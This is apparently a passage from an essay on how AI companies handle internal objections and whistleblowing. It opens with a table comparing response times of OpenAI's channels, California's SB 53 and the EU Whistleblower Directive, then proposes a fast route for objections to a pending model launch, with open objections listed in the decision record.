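| OpenAI, misconduct | Acknowledged, with an update due in nine days |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Unknown, because the policy sets no deadline |
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps no update yet |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Acknowledged, with feedback due in about 11 weeks |

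Only NASA's process suits a decision that is about to take effect. The NRC instead has a separate route for disagreement with drafts. An AI company could also have two routes, a fast one for objections to a pending launch and a slower one for objections to settled policy.

The critics are right about any channel that takes an objection off the meeting's agenda. To keep objections in view, the decision record should also list every one that has been referred to a channel and is still open, and whoever approves the launch should have to state whether it will wait for the answer. Managers then gain nothing by referring an objection elsewhere, because they still have to deal with it when they approve the launch.
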